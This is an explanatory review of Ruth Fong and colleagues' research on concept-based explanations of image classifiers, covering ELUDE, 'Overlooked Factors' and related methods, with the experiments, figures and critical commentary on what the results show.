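# Ruth Fong's research on concept-based explanations: ELUDE, "Overlooked Factors" and UFO

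## How concept-based explanations work and why Fong's group studied them

A concept-based explanation describes what an image classifier does in terms of things people can name. The classifier is a neural network that takes in a photograph and returns a class, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". A concept is a visual property that a person could mark as present or absent in the photograph, such as "bed", "sky" or "orange bill". The explanation lists which concepts count for or against a class, and by how much. Ruth Fong, a computer scientist who teaches at Princeton University, has studied how far such explanations can be trusted. She wrote three papers on the question with Vikram Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and Olga Russakovsky, also of Princeton, between June 2022 and March 2023: *ELUDE* (2022), *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022) and *UFO* (2023). The findings are the group's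 joint work, and Ramaswamy is the first author of all three papers.

The older way to explain an image classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, a coloured overlay on a photograph that marks the pixels that mattered most for the prediction. Heatmaps are quick to read, but each one covers a single image. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one heatmap than in the other. To learn how much ears matter for "cat" in general, a viewer would have to go through many more pictures by hand. A heatmap also marks a place without naming what is there. If the bright patch covers a bed, a lamp and part of a window, the viewer has to guess which of them affected the prediction. Researchers call explanations of a single image local, whereas a concept-based explanation can be global,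 meaning that it holds for a whole class.

### The recipe

In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues call the simplest version of the method the Baseline. It needs a trained classifier to explain, called the explained model, and a collection of images in which people have already labelled the concepts, called the probe dataset. The probe dataset is usually not the classifier's own training set, because few image collections have concept labels.

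The researcher runs the explained model on every probe image and writes down the class it predicts. The correct class plays no part. If the model outputs "bedroom" for a hotel lobby, then "bedroom" goes into the record, since the aim is to describe the model with its errors included. The result is a table with one row per image: a string of ones and zeros for the concepts, then the predicted class. To this table the researcher fits a linear model, which gives each class a score of the form

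*s* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each *a* is 1 if the concept is in the image and 0 if not, each *w* is that concept's coefficient for the class, and *b* is a constant. Logistic regression is the standard way to choose the coefficients. It converts scores into probabilities and adjusts the *w*'s to maximize the probability of the classes that the explained model predicted.

Without a penalty, this procedure would give nearly every concept a small coefficient, and a list of hundreds of small numbers explains little. The Baseline therefore adds an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. If including a concept would improve the fit by less than it would add to the penalty, its coefficient drops to exactly zero. The result is a sparse model, which uses only some of the available concepts. A stronger penalty gives a shorter list of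 concepts and usually a worse match with the explained model.

The Baseline doesn't use the network's internal values, but most other methods do. A late layer of the network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the final layer computes the class scores from that list. The possible lists make up the feature space. Concept-based methods commonly assume that concepts lie along directions in this space, so that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to detect a bed or a patch of sky. Ramaswamy and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *ELUDE*, but whether it holds for real networks is an empirical question.

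*Overlooked Factors* opens with the example of a photograph that a scene classifier labels "bedroom". The largest coefficient in the explanation is +4.2, for "bed". "Windowpane" has +0.8 and "sofa" −1.3. An image with all three gets 4.2 + 0.8 − 1.3 = 3.7 from them towards its score for "bedroom", and a coffee table, at −1.5, would lower that to 2.2. The class with the highest total is the explanation's prediction, which one can compare with the classifier's.

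The full explanation has 37 concepts, and 23 of the coefficients are negative. Much of the list is therefore about things a bedroom does not contain, such as drinking glasses, televisions, armchairs and sinks. That makes some sense for a classifier that has to tell bedrooms from living rooms and hotel bars. Other entries, such as "sky", are harder to interpret. Its coefficient is +1.3, higher than that of "windowpane", although few people would name the sky as a mark of a bedroom. Perhaps it stands in for a view through a window. The fit cannot show whether this is right, because it is based only on which concepts and predictions occur together in the probe images. It does not test whether removing the sky from a photograph changes the prediction.

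### The models and image collections

Nearly all of this work uses the same few materials. The scene classifier is a ResNet18, a convolutional neural network with 18 layers, trained on Places365, a dataset of about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. A convolutional network passes many small pattern detectors, called filters or units, over the image, and each responds more or less strongly at each position.

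Concept labels for scenes come from Broden, a dataset that Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled from several existing collections for *Network Dissection* (2017). It has over 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, object parts and whole scenes. Most of the concepts are outlined pixel by pixel. Two of the component collections, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), are also used separately as probe datasets.

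The standard collection for birds is CUB, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The original attribute labels are noisy, so bottleneck models use a version that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) cleaned by majority vote within each species for *Concept Bottleneck Models*. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. The labels therefore describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so an attribute can count as present even when a branch hides it.

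### What the main methods produce

Researchers use the term "concept-based" for methods with quite different outputs. NetDissect, by Bau and colleagues, labels individual units with concepts. For each unit, it takes the image regions with the top 0.5 percent of responses and measures their overlap with the outlined area of each Broden concept. It names the unit after the concept with the greatest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 4 percent of the two areas combined. The output is a list of units and the concepts they detect, such as lamps, but it does not show whether a unit matters for any prediction. A unit that responds consistently to something outside Broden's vocabulary still scores poorly.

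In earlier work, *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) addressed a weakness in that approach. They pointed out that a layer has far fewer filters than there are concepts in a complex scene, so the network must represent at least some concepts by combinations of filters. For each concept, they learned a vector of weights over all the filters in a layer, and this vector stands for the concept. Combinations beat the best single filter on average, and by up to four times for some colours. Most concepts needed several filters, and many filters were used for several concepts.

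TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a network's prediction of a class is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. Been Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the network's responses to, say, striped things from its responses to random images. This gives a direction for "striped". They then compute the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. This share is TCAV's output for that concept and class. Because any random set of pictures also gives a direction, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose shares do not differ reliably from one half.

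Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) comes closer to the bedroom example. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) take the final layer's weights for a class and rewrite them as a sum of concept directions with positive coefficients, plus a residual that no concept accounts for. Each concept has its own heatmap. In their living-room example, "wall" contributes 24.8 percent of the score, "sofa" 9.3 and "table" 6.25, while the residual contributes 40.2. For a topiary garden, the residual is nearly 46 percent, more than twice the share of "hedge". The size of this unexplained share, even in successful explanations, became the starting point for ELUDE.

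Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck models predict the concepts first and then the class from the concepts alone, rather than explaining a finished classifier. This lets users change a prediction by correcting a concept. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that value and see the arthritis grade change. The loss of accuracy was modest on CUB, where their best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9 percent of the birds, compared with 17.5 percent for a standard network.

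In the same experiments, Koh and colleagues used a linear model to predict the bird attributes from a standard network. The average error was 9.3 percent, compared with about 3 percent for the bottleneck models. This is a concern for anyone working on finished classifiers, because the linear directions that the other methods rely on were only partly present in the standard network.

Bottleneck models pass on a number for each concept rather than a yes or no. In the lecture *Directions in Interpretability*, Fong (2022) used the example of a sheepdog, for which the value for "fur" might be 9.2. Such values are hard to interpret, and they can carry hidden information about the image beyond the presence of fur. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes several later methods for converting an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, one of which needs only a small set of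 concept-labelled images.

### Fong's route to the question

Fong worked on heatmaps before she turned to concepts. Her page at Princeton University lists a 2017 paper with Andrea Vedaldi, her co-author on Net2Vec, on finding the image regions that a classifier depends on. It also lists a 2019 sequel in which they and Mandela Patrick learn a mask of limited size that changes the model's output as much as possible. She received her doctorate from Oxford in 2020 and joined Princeton's computer science department the next year in a teaching post. Princeton University's profile *Ruth Fong* still gives her title as Lecturer. According to Schwarz (2022), in the university news profile *Ruth Fong*, the department keeps the teaching load low enough for other academic work, a model it calls "teaching + x". For Fong, much of that other work has been joint research with Russakovsky's lab.

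In a November 2022 lecture, Fong said that researchers had spent the past decade mostly trying to understand and approximate convolutional classifiers. She called for methods for other kinds of model and for attention to people at every stage, from design to evaluation to release. In March 2023 she gave a revised version in Tübingen, *Directions in Interpretability* (Fong, 2023), which put the move from heatmaps to concepts under its own heading. Almost all the evidence she presented under that heading concerned problems with concepts, and she advised being realistic about the limitations and working on them.

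The interest in people also came from HIVE, a study Fong summarised in both lectures. Her group had tested heatmaps and other visual explanations on paid volunteers. When a prediction was wrong, more than half of the participants were still at least somewhat confident that it was correct. When asked to pick the right class in these cases, they did about as well as random guessing.

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues, including Fong and Russakovsky, then interviewed 20 people who use an image classifier by choice, through the bird identification app Merlin. They showed these users four kinds of explanation for the app's answers. The explanations were mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so the study measured what people like and expect, not whether an explanation helps them. Heatmaps drew the most mixed reactions. Many users complained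 that the overlay merely highlighted the bird, and one asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Users responded better to concepts, because birders already teach each other to identify birds by naming parts. But several found the coefficients baffling ("Like is 1.7 good?"), and some found the format overwhelming.

*Overlooked Factors* cites these interviews as evidence that people prefer concepts to heatmaps and examples. That is fair, but it omits the most popular choice, prototypes, which 14 of the 20 users picked. Prototypes draw boxes around parts of the user's photograph and match them to parts of pictures the model was trained on. A preference survey also can't settle a question raised by two users with some knowledge of AI, who asked whether a list of concepts meant that the app really worked in two steps or whether a separate program had produced the list afterwards.

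The second answer is the right one for the Baseline and for every other method that explains a finished classifier, and the three Princeton papers examine its consequences. Ramaswamy, Kim, Fong and Russakovsky wrote all three, joined by Nicole Meister on ELUDE. ELUDE appeared in June 2022 and separates what named concepts explain about a classifier from what they leave unexplained. *Overlooked Factors* followed later that year and was presented at CVPR 2023, a leading computer vision conference. It tests the methods' assumptions about the probe dataset, how easily a network can learn the concepts, and how many concepts a person can handle. UFO, released in March 2023, treats closeness to the model and ease of reading as two settings that a user can trade against each other.

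## ELUDE: separating what named concepts explain from what they leave over

IBD leaves a large residual that is hard to study because it has as many dimensions as the feature space. ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled Decomposition) tries to make this residual small enough to inspect. Ramaswamy and colleagues first explain as much of the model's output as they can with named concepts, then add a few directions from the feature space to cover the rest. They call these directions unlabelled features because they help predict the output but have no concept name.

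### Two fits, one after the other

The first fit is the sparse linear model of the Baseline. For a probe image *x*, *A*(*x*) is the string of ones and zeros for its concepts, and *ŷ* is the class that the explained model predicted. The researchers look for the matrix of concept weights *W*_A that minimizes

Σ CrossEntropy(*ŷ*, *W*_Aᵀ*A*(*x*)) + λ‖*W*_A‖₁

where the sum runs over the probe images. Cross-entropy is low when the explanation gives a high probability to the class that the model predicted. The second term is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

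They then freeze *W*_A and bring in *f*(*x*), the image's values in the feature space. The second fit minimizes

Σ CrossEntropy(*ŷ*, *W*_Aᵀ*A*(*x*) + (*U*ᵀ*V*)ᵀ*f*(*x*))

over *U* and *V*. The matrix *U* reduces *f*(*x*) to *r* numbers, which are the unlabelled features, and *V* gives each of them a weight for every class. The number *r* is the rank.

ELUDE fits the concept weights before the feature weights so that the concepts explain as much of the model as they can. If both were fitted together, copying the network's final layer into the feature weights and setting every concept weight to zero would match the model perfectly without using any concepts, making the explanation useless. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), which appeared a month before ELUDE, also fixes the concept weights and then fits a linear residual on the features. It does this to recover lost accuracy, whereas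 ELUDE limits the residual's rank so that a person can study it.

A ResNet18 produces 512 numbers per image at this layer, but a rank of 8 leaves only eight to interpret. If the rank is very low, one direction may have to represent several unrelated things. To choose the rank, Ramaswamy and colleagues find the smallest one at which the features alone can mimic the model, then subtract the number of concepts in use. For a classifier with 16 classes this gives 32 − 29 = 3, but the results levelled off at about 8. The researchers suggest this is because the 29 concepts don't cover all 16 classes. The subtraction also assumes that every concept replaces a whole direction, which is optimistic when "sky", "tree" and "ceiling" all help to tell indoors from outdoors.

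### How much the concepts explain

The main experiments use the Places365 scene classifier, with ADE20k as the probe dataset. The concepts are the 112 objects and parts that occur in at least 150 of the 11,839 training images. The measure, called the share explained, is the percentage of held-out test images on which the explanation gives the same class as the model.

To put that share in context, the researchers estimate how well anything fitted on these images could do. They train a new final layer on the probe dataset, using the model's full feature space, and measure how often it agrees with the model. They call this agreement rate the upper bound; this report calls it the ceiling. It shows roughly how much is lost by using a different and much smaller set of photographs than the model was trained on. It isn't a strict limit, because the model computes its own predictions from the same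 features.

When the 365 scenes are merged into indoor and outdoor, six concepts explain 95.7 percent of the predictions, close to the maximum of 97.7 percent. Positive coefficients count towards "outdoor". The coefficients are +2.14 for sky, −1.59 for floor, +1.44 for tree, −1.32 for wall, +0.87 for building and −0.61 for ceiling. A terrace with sky, a tree, a floor and a wall scores 2.14 + 1.44 − 1.59 − 1.32 = +0.67, so the explanation predicts "outdoor". Adding a roof that counts as a ceiling would lower the score to +0.06. Both sums leave out the constant term, which the paper does not report.

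With 16 classes, the share explained by concepts alone falls to 46.2 percent, against a ceiling of 78.0, and it varies widely by class. The explanation matches the model on 99.0 percent of the images the model assigns to "home/hotel" and 93.5 percent of those it assigns to commercial buildings and towns. For seven classes, including "indoor-cultural" and "mountains/desert/sky", it matches none. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that ADE20k has more images of some classes, such as homes and hotels, than of others. An explanation that always answered "home/hotel" would get some credit, so 46.2 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Adding four unlabelled features raises the share above 70 percent, and adding eight raises it above 75, close to the ceiling.

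The full set of 365 classes needs a much higher rank. Even with 660 Broden concepts to choose from, the explanation passes 65 percent only at rank 32 and 70 percent at rank 64. Concepts alone never recover 46 of the 121 scenes that the model predicts more than 25 times on ADE20k. The eight scenes they recover best include bedrooms, kitchens, bathrooms and streets, which have distinctive and well-labelled contents.

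ELUDE and IBD can be compared on the same classifier. ELUDE permits negative weights and IBD does not, so only ELUDE can list concepts that count against a class. Ramaswamy and colleagues print the top six concepts from each method for six randomly chosen scenes and conclude that the important ones tend to agree. That conclusion is generous, because the paired lists share 8 of 36 entries, and none for "embassy". Negative weights account for some of the difference, and the L1 penalty accounts for more, because it favours common concepts such as "floor" and "sky" over rare ones. Still, two reasonable methods produced quite different explanations of the same model's predictions.

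### What the unlabelled features look like

To find out what an unlabelled feature responds to, the researchers look at the photographs that score highest and lowest on it. At ranks 1 and 2 they saw no clear theme. At rank 4, one direction of the 16-class explanation had castle-like buildings at one end, and another had people eating. They also mention bowling alleys, shop windows and golf courses. A user could label these things in the probe images, add them to the concept list and run the method again to leave less unexplained.

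These names are guesses from a handful of extreme images. The features themselves are not unique either, because mixing the rows of *U* in any reversible way and adjusting *V* to compensate leaves the explanation's predictions exactly the same. The fit therefore determines the space that the unlabelled features span, but not which directions within it count as individual features, so "castle-like buildings" may describe only one of many equally good choices.

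The space as a whole does seem useful. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the scene classifier into 16 smaller ones, each choosing among the scenes in one group, and dropped two that gave nearly the same answer for every image. They then explained the remaining 14 with the unlabelled features already learned for the 16-class model. These features explained the classifiers clearly better than random directions did, but worse than features fitted to each classifier separately. In a related test, a rank-64 space learned from only three of the classifiers explained all of them as well as a rank-16 space learned from all 14. Since all 14 were parts of one network, these results do not show that the features would carry over to a model trained for another purpose.

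### A test on a model built from concepts

A concept bottleneck model should be the easy case because it computes the class only from its concept scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a bird classifier that Koh and colleagues had trained on concepts and species jointly. The concept term in its training objective had a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 in Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird model, so its training put much more emphasis on predicting the concepts correctly.

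Labelled concepts explained only 29.4 percent of its predictions. For an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds, the figure was 26.6 percent. With eight unlabelled features the share for the bottleneck model rose above 80 percent, while the ordinary network needed 32. (The paper's introduction gives 16 for the bottleneck model, but the experiment and the appendix both give 8.)

The researchers infer that the ordinary network relies less on the concepts. The first pair of numbers only weakly supports this, because the test split has about 1,160 photographs and each percentage therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The gap between 8 and 32 is larger, but the bottleneck model also starts from a smaller feature space, since ELUDE uses that model's concept layer, which has 112 numbers.

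The mismatch in weights is more striking. A bottleneck model has its own weights from concepts to species, which can be compared with ELUDE's. For the average species, the two lists of the ten most important concepts had about two in common. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 112 concepts would share 0.9 on average.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the low share to the model's continuous concept scores. Turning the scores into near yes-or-no values greatly reduced accuracy, so the model evidently depends on the hidden information that continuous scores can carry. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this leakage, and cites earlier evidence that continuous scores let the final step use information about other concepts or about the class. The unlabelled features fit this account. At rank 4, some directions picked out a single kind of bird, such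 as the roadrunner or the rock wren, which the concept-only explanation had never identified. Each of these directions is a weighted sum of scores with names like "orange bill", because the feature space here is the concept layer.

Noisy labels may also be part of the reason. Koh and colleagues trained on labels cleaned by majority vote, but ELUDE's description of its labels mentions only the removal of rare attributes. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) fed the true labels to a model trained to predict species from concepts. It was right 99 percent of the time with majority-vote labels, which almost identify the species by themselves, and 37 percent of the time with the original labels of each photograph. ELUDE's 29.4 percent is much closer to 37 percent. If ELUDE used the original labels, noise in them probably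 accounts for some of the missing 70 percent, and the result is weaker evidence of hidden information than it looks.

### Whether the leftover is really something else

ELUDE's central claim is that the unlabelled features contain information that the labelled concepts do not. The second objective doesn't ensure this, because it rewards agreement with the model's predictions and has no term that discourages an unlabelled feature from tracking beds or sky. The L1 penalty makes some overlap likely, since it shrinks the weights of the concepts it keeps and, in the 16-class explanation, removed 83 of the 112 concepts. The second fit can restore what the penalty took away, and the restored part then counts as unexplained by concepts. This doesn't change the share explained by concepts alone, which the first fit determines, but it leaves doubt about what the rest contains.

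Ramaswamy and colleagues used heatmaps to compare the regions that mattered to the original model with those that mattered to the unlabelled part, and measured how far each overlapped with labelled objects. The average overlap was 8.8 percent for the original model and 6.5 percent for the unlabelled part, and it was lower for 21 of 29 objects. This is some evidence that the unlabelled part depends less on labelled objects, but about three quarters of the overlap remains. Overlap also mostly rose for background objects such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling, which is awkward because these are among the concepts that the first fit uses most.

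Zabounidis and colleagues showed how bad the problem can get in a related kind of model, which learns a concept layer and an unrestricted residual together. On the birds with majority-vote labels, such a model was 79 percent accurate. It was still 75 percent accurate when they replaced its concepts with those of another bird chosen at random, so it had hardly been using them. A pure bottleneck model fell to 2 percent after the same swap. Adding a training penalty on the information shared between concepts and residual lowered the first model's accuracy after the swap from 75 to 19 percent. ELUDE's fixed order protects it from the extreme case, but such a penalty would have been a natural addition to its second fit.

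A linear explanation can leave part of a model's behavior unexplained even when its list of concepts is complete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives the example of a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express that rule, so a linear explanation needs extra features such as "the first without the second". Some of what ELUDE finds may therefore be combinations of named concepts rather than new concepts.

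All this supports the ELUDE paper's warning that others might call a model or a concept list sufficiently interpretable because the unlabelled space has few dimensions. In the 16-class model, that space had only eight dimensions, but they accounted for about 30 percentage points of the predictions.

### Finding the features first and naming them afterwards

ELUDE starts with named concepts and looks for what they leave unexplained. Several methods from 2026 instead find candidate concepts first and name them afterwards. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) begins with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts an image's features into a new list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number that remains in use is a candidate concept. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, is given ten photographs that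 activate the candidate and ten that do not, and proposes a name. It then marks the concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images. Because the name is only a hypothesis, the researchers train a new concept layer on these marks and put a sparse linear classifier on top.

This gave 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When about five concepts had to account for 95 percent of each class score, accuracy was 73.7 percent on CUB, compared with 76.7 percent for the original network, and 72.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 76.2 percent. Leakage remains, however. On CUB, a version with random words as concept names did about as well once explanations used ten or more concepts.

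Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, come closer to ELUDE's second stage. They start with a pool of 8,192 unnamed features and a black-box "teacher" classifier. In each round, they find the images where the current selection matches the teacher worst and add the feature that best explains the remaining difference. An automated agent names the features only after the selection is complete. The method needed 34 concepts for a set of ten easily distinguished classes and 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion. Its accuracy ranged from 1.1 points above the teacher's on flowers to 2.2 below on the lesions. These accuracy differences cannot be compared with ELUDE's share explained, because two classifiers can be right equally often and still disagree about many images.

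Each selected feature can be examined by itself, unlike ELUDE's directions, which are interchangeable. The names can still be wrong. The agent called one feature a fuel nozzle or filler inlet, but that feature also responded to several images that probably show chainsaw handles. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check every name, which is feasible for a few dozen concepts but hardly for thousands.

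## Overlooked Factors: the probe dataset, the learnability of concepts and the limits of users

ELUDE's explanations depend on the photographs and concepts people choose, and people then have to read them. In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy, Kim, Fong and Russakovsky tested how much the photographs, the concepts and the reader matter for existing methods.

### Same model, different photographs

The researchers explained the Places365 scene classifier twice with each method, once using ADE20k as the probe dataset and once using Pascal. With the Baseline, the top concepts barely overlap between the two datasets. For "hockey arena", ADE20k gives grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, while Pascal gives plaything and road. For "corn field", ADE20k gives field, plant, sky and streetlight, while Pascal gives tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. Of ten randomly chosen scenes, only "hardware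 store" has more than one top concept in common, and only if "shelf" and "shelves" count as the same concept. Pascal's top five concepts for "bedroom" include sofa, which was evidence against a bedroom in the paper's opening example.

NetDissect gave similar results. It found 123 units that respond strongly to some concept in both datasets, but many were labelled quite differently in each. Unit 239, for example, is labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The main text reports 60 units with quite different labels, and the appendix reports 69. The conference slides by Ramaswamy and colleagues give 56 percent, which matches the higher count. The count depends on judgement, since the appendix classes "car" and "bus" as very different but "computer" and "TV monitor" as similar.

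A unit might respond to both pool tables and horses, in which case both names would be right. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed NetDissect's 4 percent threshold for both concepts. But the two datasets use different words for some of the same things. ADE20k has "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane" where Pascal has "bus", "train" and "airplane". In 18 of the 69 cases the Pascal name is one of these three, and the overlap in ADE20k is exactly zero in all 18. Those zeros probably reflect the difference in vocabulary, so the true number of units that respond to both concepts could be well above seven.

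For TCAV, the researchers learned a direction for each of 32 common concepts in each dataset and compared the pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.087 according to the table and the 32 values in the appendix, although the text gives 0.078. Random directions in a space of 512 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the pairs are only slightly more alike than random ones. The two directions for "sofa", for example, have a cosine of −0.009, yet each ranks a photograph with a sofa above one without it more than 90 percent of the time in its own dataset.

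Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two datasets' photographs show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Pascal's "bedroom" images tend to be close-ups of a person or animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room. The ceilings are consistent with this. A final layer refitted on Pascal reproduces 63.7 percent of the scene classifier's predictions, compared with 75.7 percent for ADE20k. For the bird bottleneck model, explained with CUB images much like those it was trained on, the figure is 89.3 percent. Dataset size also contributes to the gap between Pascal and ADE20k, however, because Pascal has only about half as many images from which to fit 365 classes.

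Later theory helps to explain the TCAV result. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple kind of concept vector, the average features of images with the concept minus the average features of images without it. If the images without sofas change from streets and kitchens to sheep and aeroplanes, the second average changes, and so does the vector for "sofa", even though the network and the sofa images stay the same. The researchers call the set of images without the concept "rather arbitrary" and note that earlier work had largely overlooked its effect.

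Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, accept the finding about probe datasets and add a second source of instability. TCAV draws its comparison images at random, and a different draw from the same dataset gives a different vector. They prove that this variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, and confirm it in experiments. The TCAV score can remain unstable even after the vector has stabilized, if many images have a sensitivity very close to zero. With few random images, a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run, indicating a clear influence, and 0.5 in the next, indicating none.

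This suggests a control that *Overlooked Factors* lacks, which is to compare vectors learned from two random halves of ADE20k. Those would also differ somewhat, and without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the gap between ADE20k and Pascal comes from the kind of photograph and how much from having too few of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the probe dataset. That warning holds in both cases, and seeing "dog" listed as evidence for a corn field would probably convince a user of it.

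### Are the concepts easier to learn than the classes?

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first detects the bed and then uses it to recognise the room. If beds were harder to detect than bedrooms, this explanation would be doubtful. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared the learnability of concepts with that of classes. For each concept, they trained a linear classifier on the features that an ImageNet-trained ResNet18 extracted from the probe images. For the classes, they used the explained model's scores.

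Their measure is normalised average precision. Precision is the share of flagged images that really contain the concept, and recall is the share of images with the concept that the classifier flags. Average precision is the mean precision as the threshold loosens and recall rises. Precision also depends on the base rate, the proportion of all images that contain the concept. For recall *R*, false-positive rate *F* and base rate *p*,

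precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

A detector that finds 80 percent of the dogs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the images without one would have a precision of 0.096 / (0.096 + 0.0088) = 0.92 in Pascal, where *p* is 0.12. If only 1 image in 365 contained a dog, the same detector's precision would be 0.18. To compare common and rare things fairly, the researchers computed every precision at a fixed base rate, 1/365 for the scenes and 1/200 for the birds.

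The median score was 7.6 percent for Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for bird species. The researchers then looked at the five most important concepts in IBD's explanations of ten random scenes. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were used to explain, including at least one for every scene. "Bathroom", for example, scored 43.3, higher than all five of its concepts: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

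The comparison favours the classes, though. A concept could be included with just over ten positive examples, while the scene classifier had learned from several thousand photographs per class on average. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites the result for the difficulty of learning concepts when many of them are rare. The concept classifiers also used features trained on ImageNet rather than on scenes. According to a footnote, features from a Places365 model made no significant difference. This answers the objection about features for the scenes, but not the one about the number of examples.

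For the birds, the features are the bigger problem. Each CUB concept applies to at least ten species, so it has more examples than any single species. But the species scores come from a model trained on birds, and Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted the same attributes with an error of only about 3 percent. The measure is also strict, since a detector with 97 percent recall and a 3 percent false-positive rate has a precision of 0.14 at a base rate of 1/200. The median of 2.3 percent is therefore poor evidence that a bird classifier cannot detect these concepts.

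Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that learnability is necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient. Some learnability is surely necessary, because a network cannot use a concept that it cannot detect. But they require a concept to be easier to learn than the class, which is harder to defend. A network could combine weak evidence for a toilet, a shower and a countertop and recognise bathrooms more reliably than it recognises any one of the three.

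The other half of the claim, that learnability is not sufficient, now has strong support. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers, or probes, for 148 Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet50. For a concept such as "horse", they collected horse-free images that the probe had misclassified as horses. They then trained a second probe with these images as its positive examples, so its training data included no labelled horses. Across the concepts, the second probes were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet". Much of what an ordinary horse probe detects must therefore be pasture, fences and other things that often surround horses.

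In a further test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55. Pasted backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for some of the drop, but probes trained to match the object's outline lost much less (0.63 to 0.59). These results probably also explain the differences between ADE20k and Pascal, since a probe that relies on surroundings will find a different direction when the surroundings change. The standard probes improved steadily with more training images, which strengthens the objection that the concepts in *Overlooked Factors* had too few examples.

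### How many concepts people can use

The longest explanations use hundreds of concepts, so Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many a person can handle. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and adapted the interface of HIVE, the group's earlier study of visual explanations. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used their answers to compute scores for four scene classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

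The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the model when given the true concept labels, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have seen the right answer on the screen.

| Explanation | Median time per image | Present concepts recognised | Model's class identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% ± 27.7 | 64.8% ± 23.9 |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% ± 28.5 | 63.2% ± 26.9 |
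| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% ± 24.9 | 63.6% ± 22.2 |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% ± 30.2 |

Participants took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts, but accuracy hardly changed, probably because the extra concepts have small coefficients, so missing them seldom changes which class scores highest. For the concept groups, accuracy is based on the class that scores highest given participants' answers, so it reflects both those answers and the score calculation, whereas accuracy for example images is based on participants' own guesses.

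The numbers after the ± signs are large standard deviations. If they describe differences between participants, eight concepts beat example images by 4.8 points, with a standard error of nearly 8. The study therefore gives no good evidence that concepts help people predict the model better than examples do, and examples are quicker. The drop in recognition from 8 to 32 concepts is more reliable, at about 15 points, more than twice its standard error. All the accuracies would probably be lower on an unselected set of photographs, where the explanation is often wrong.

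The limit of 32 concepts comes from a separate part of the study. Participants saw bar charts of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts match the model, and chose the explanation they preferred. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts got 82 percent of the votes (28, 33 and 21 percent respectively), and only 6 percent went to 64. One participant wrote "the lesser, the better", while others wanted the most accurate explanation.

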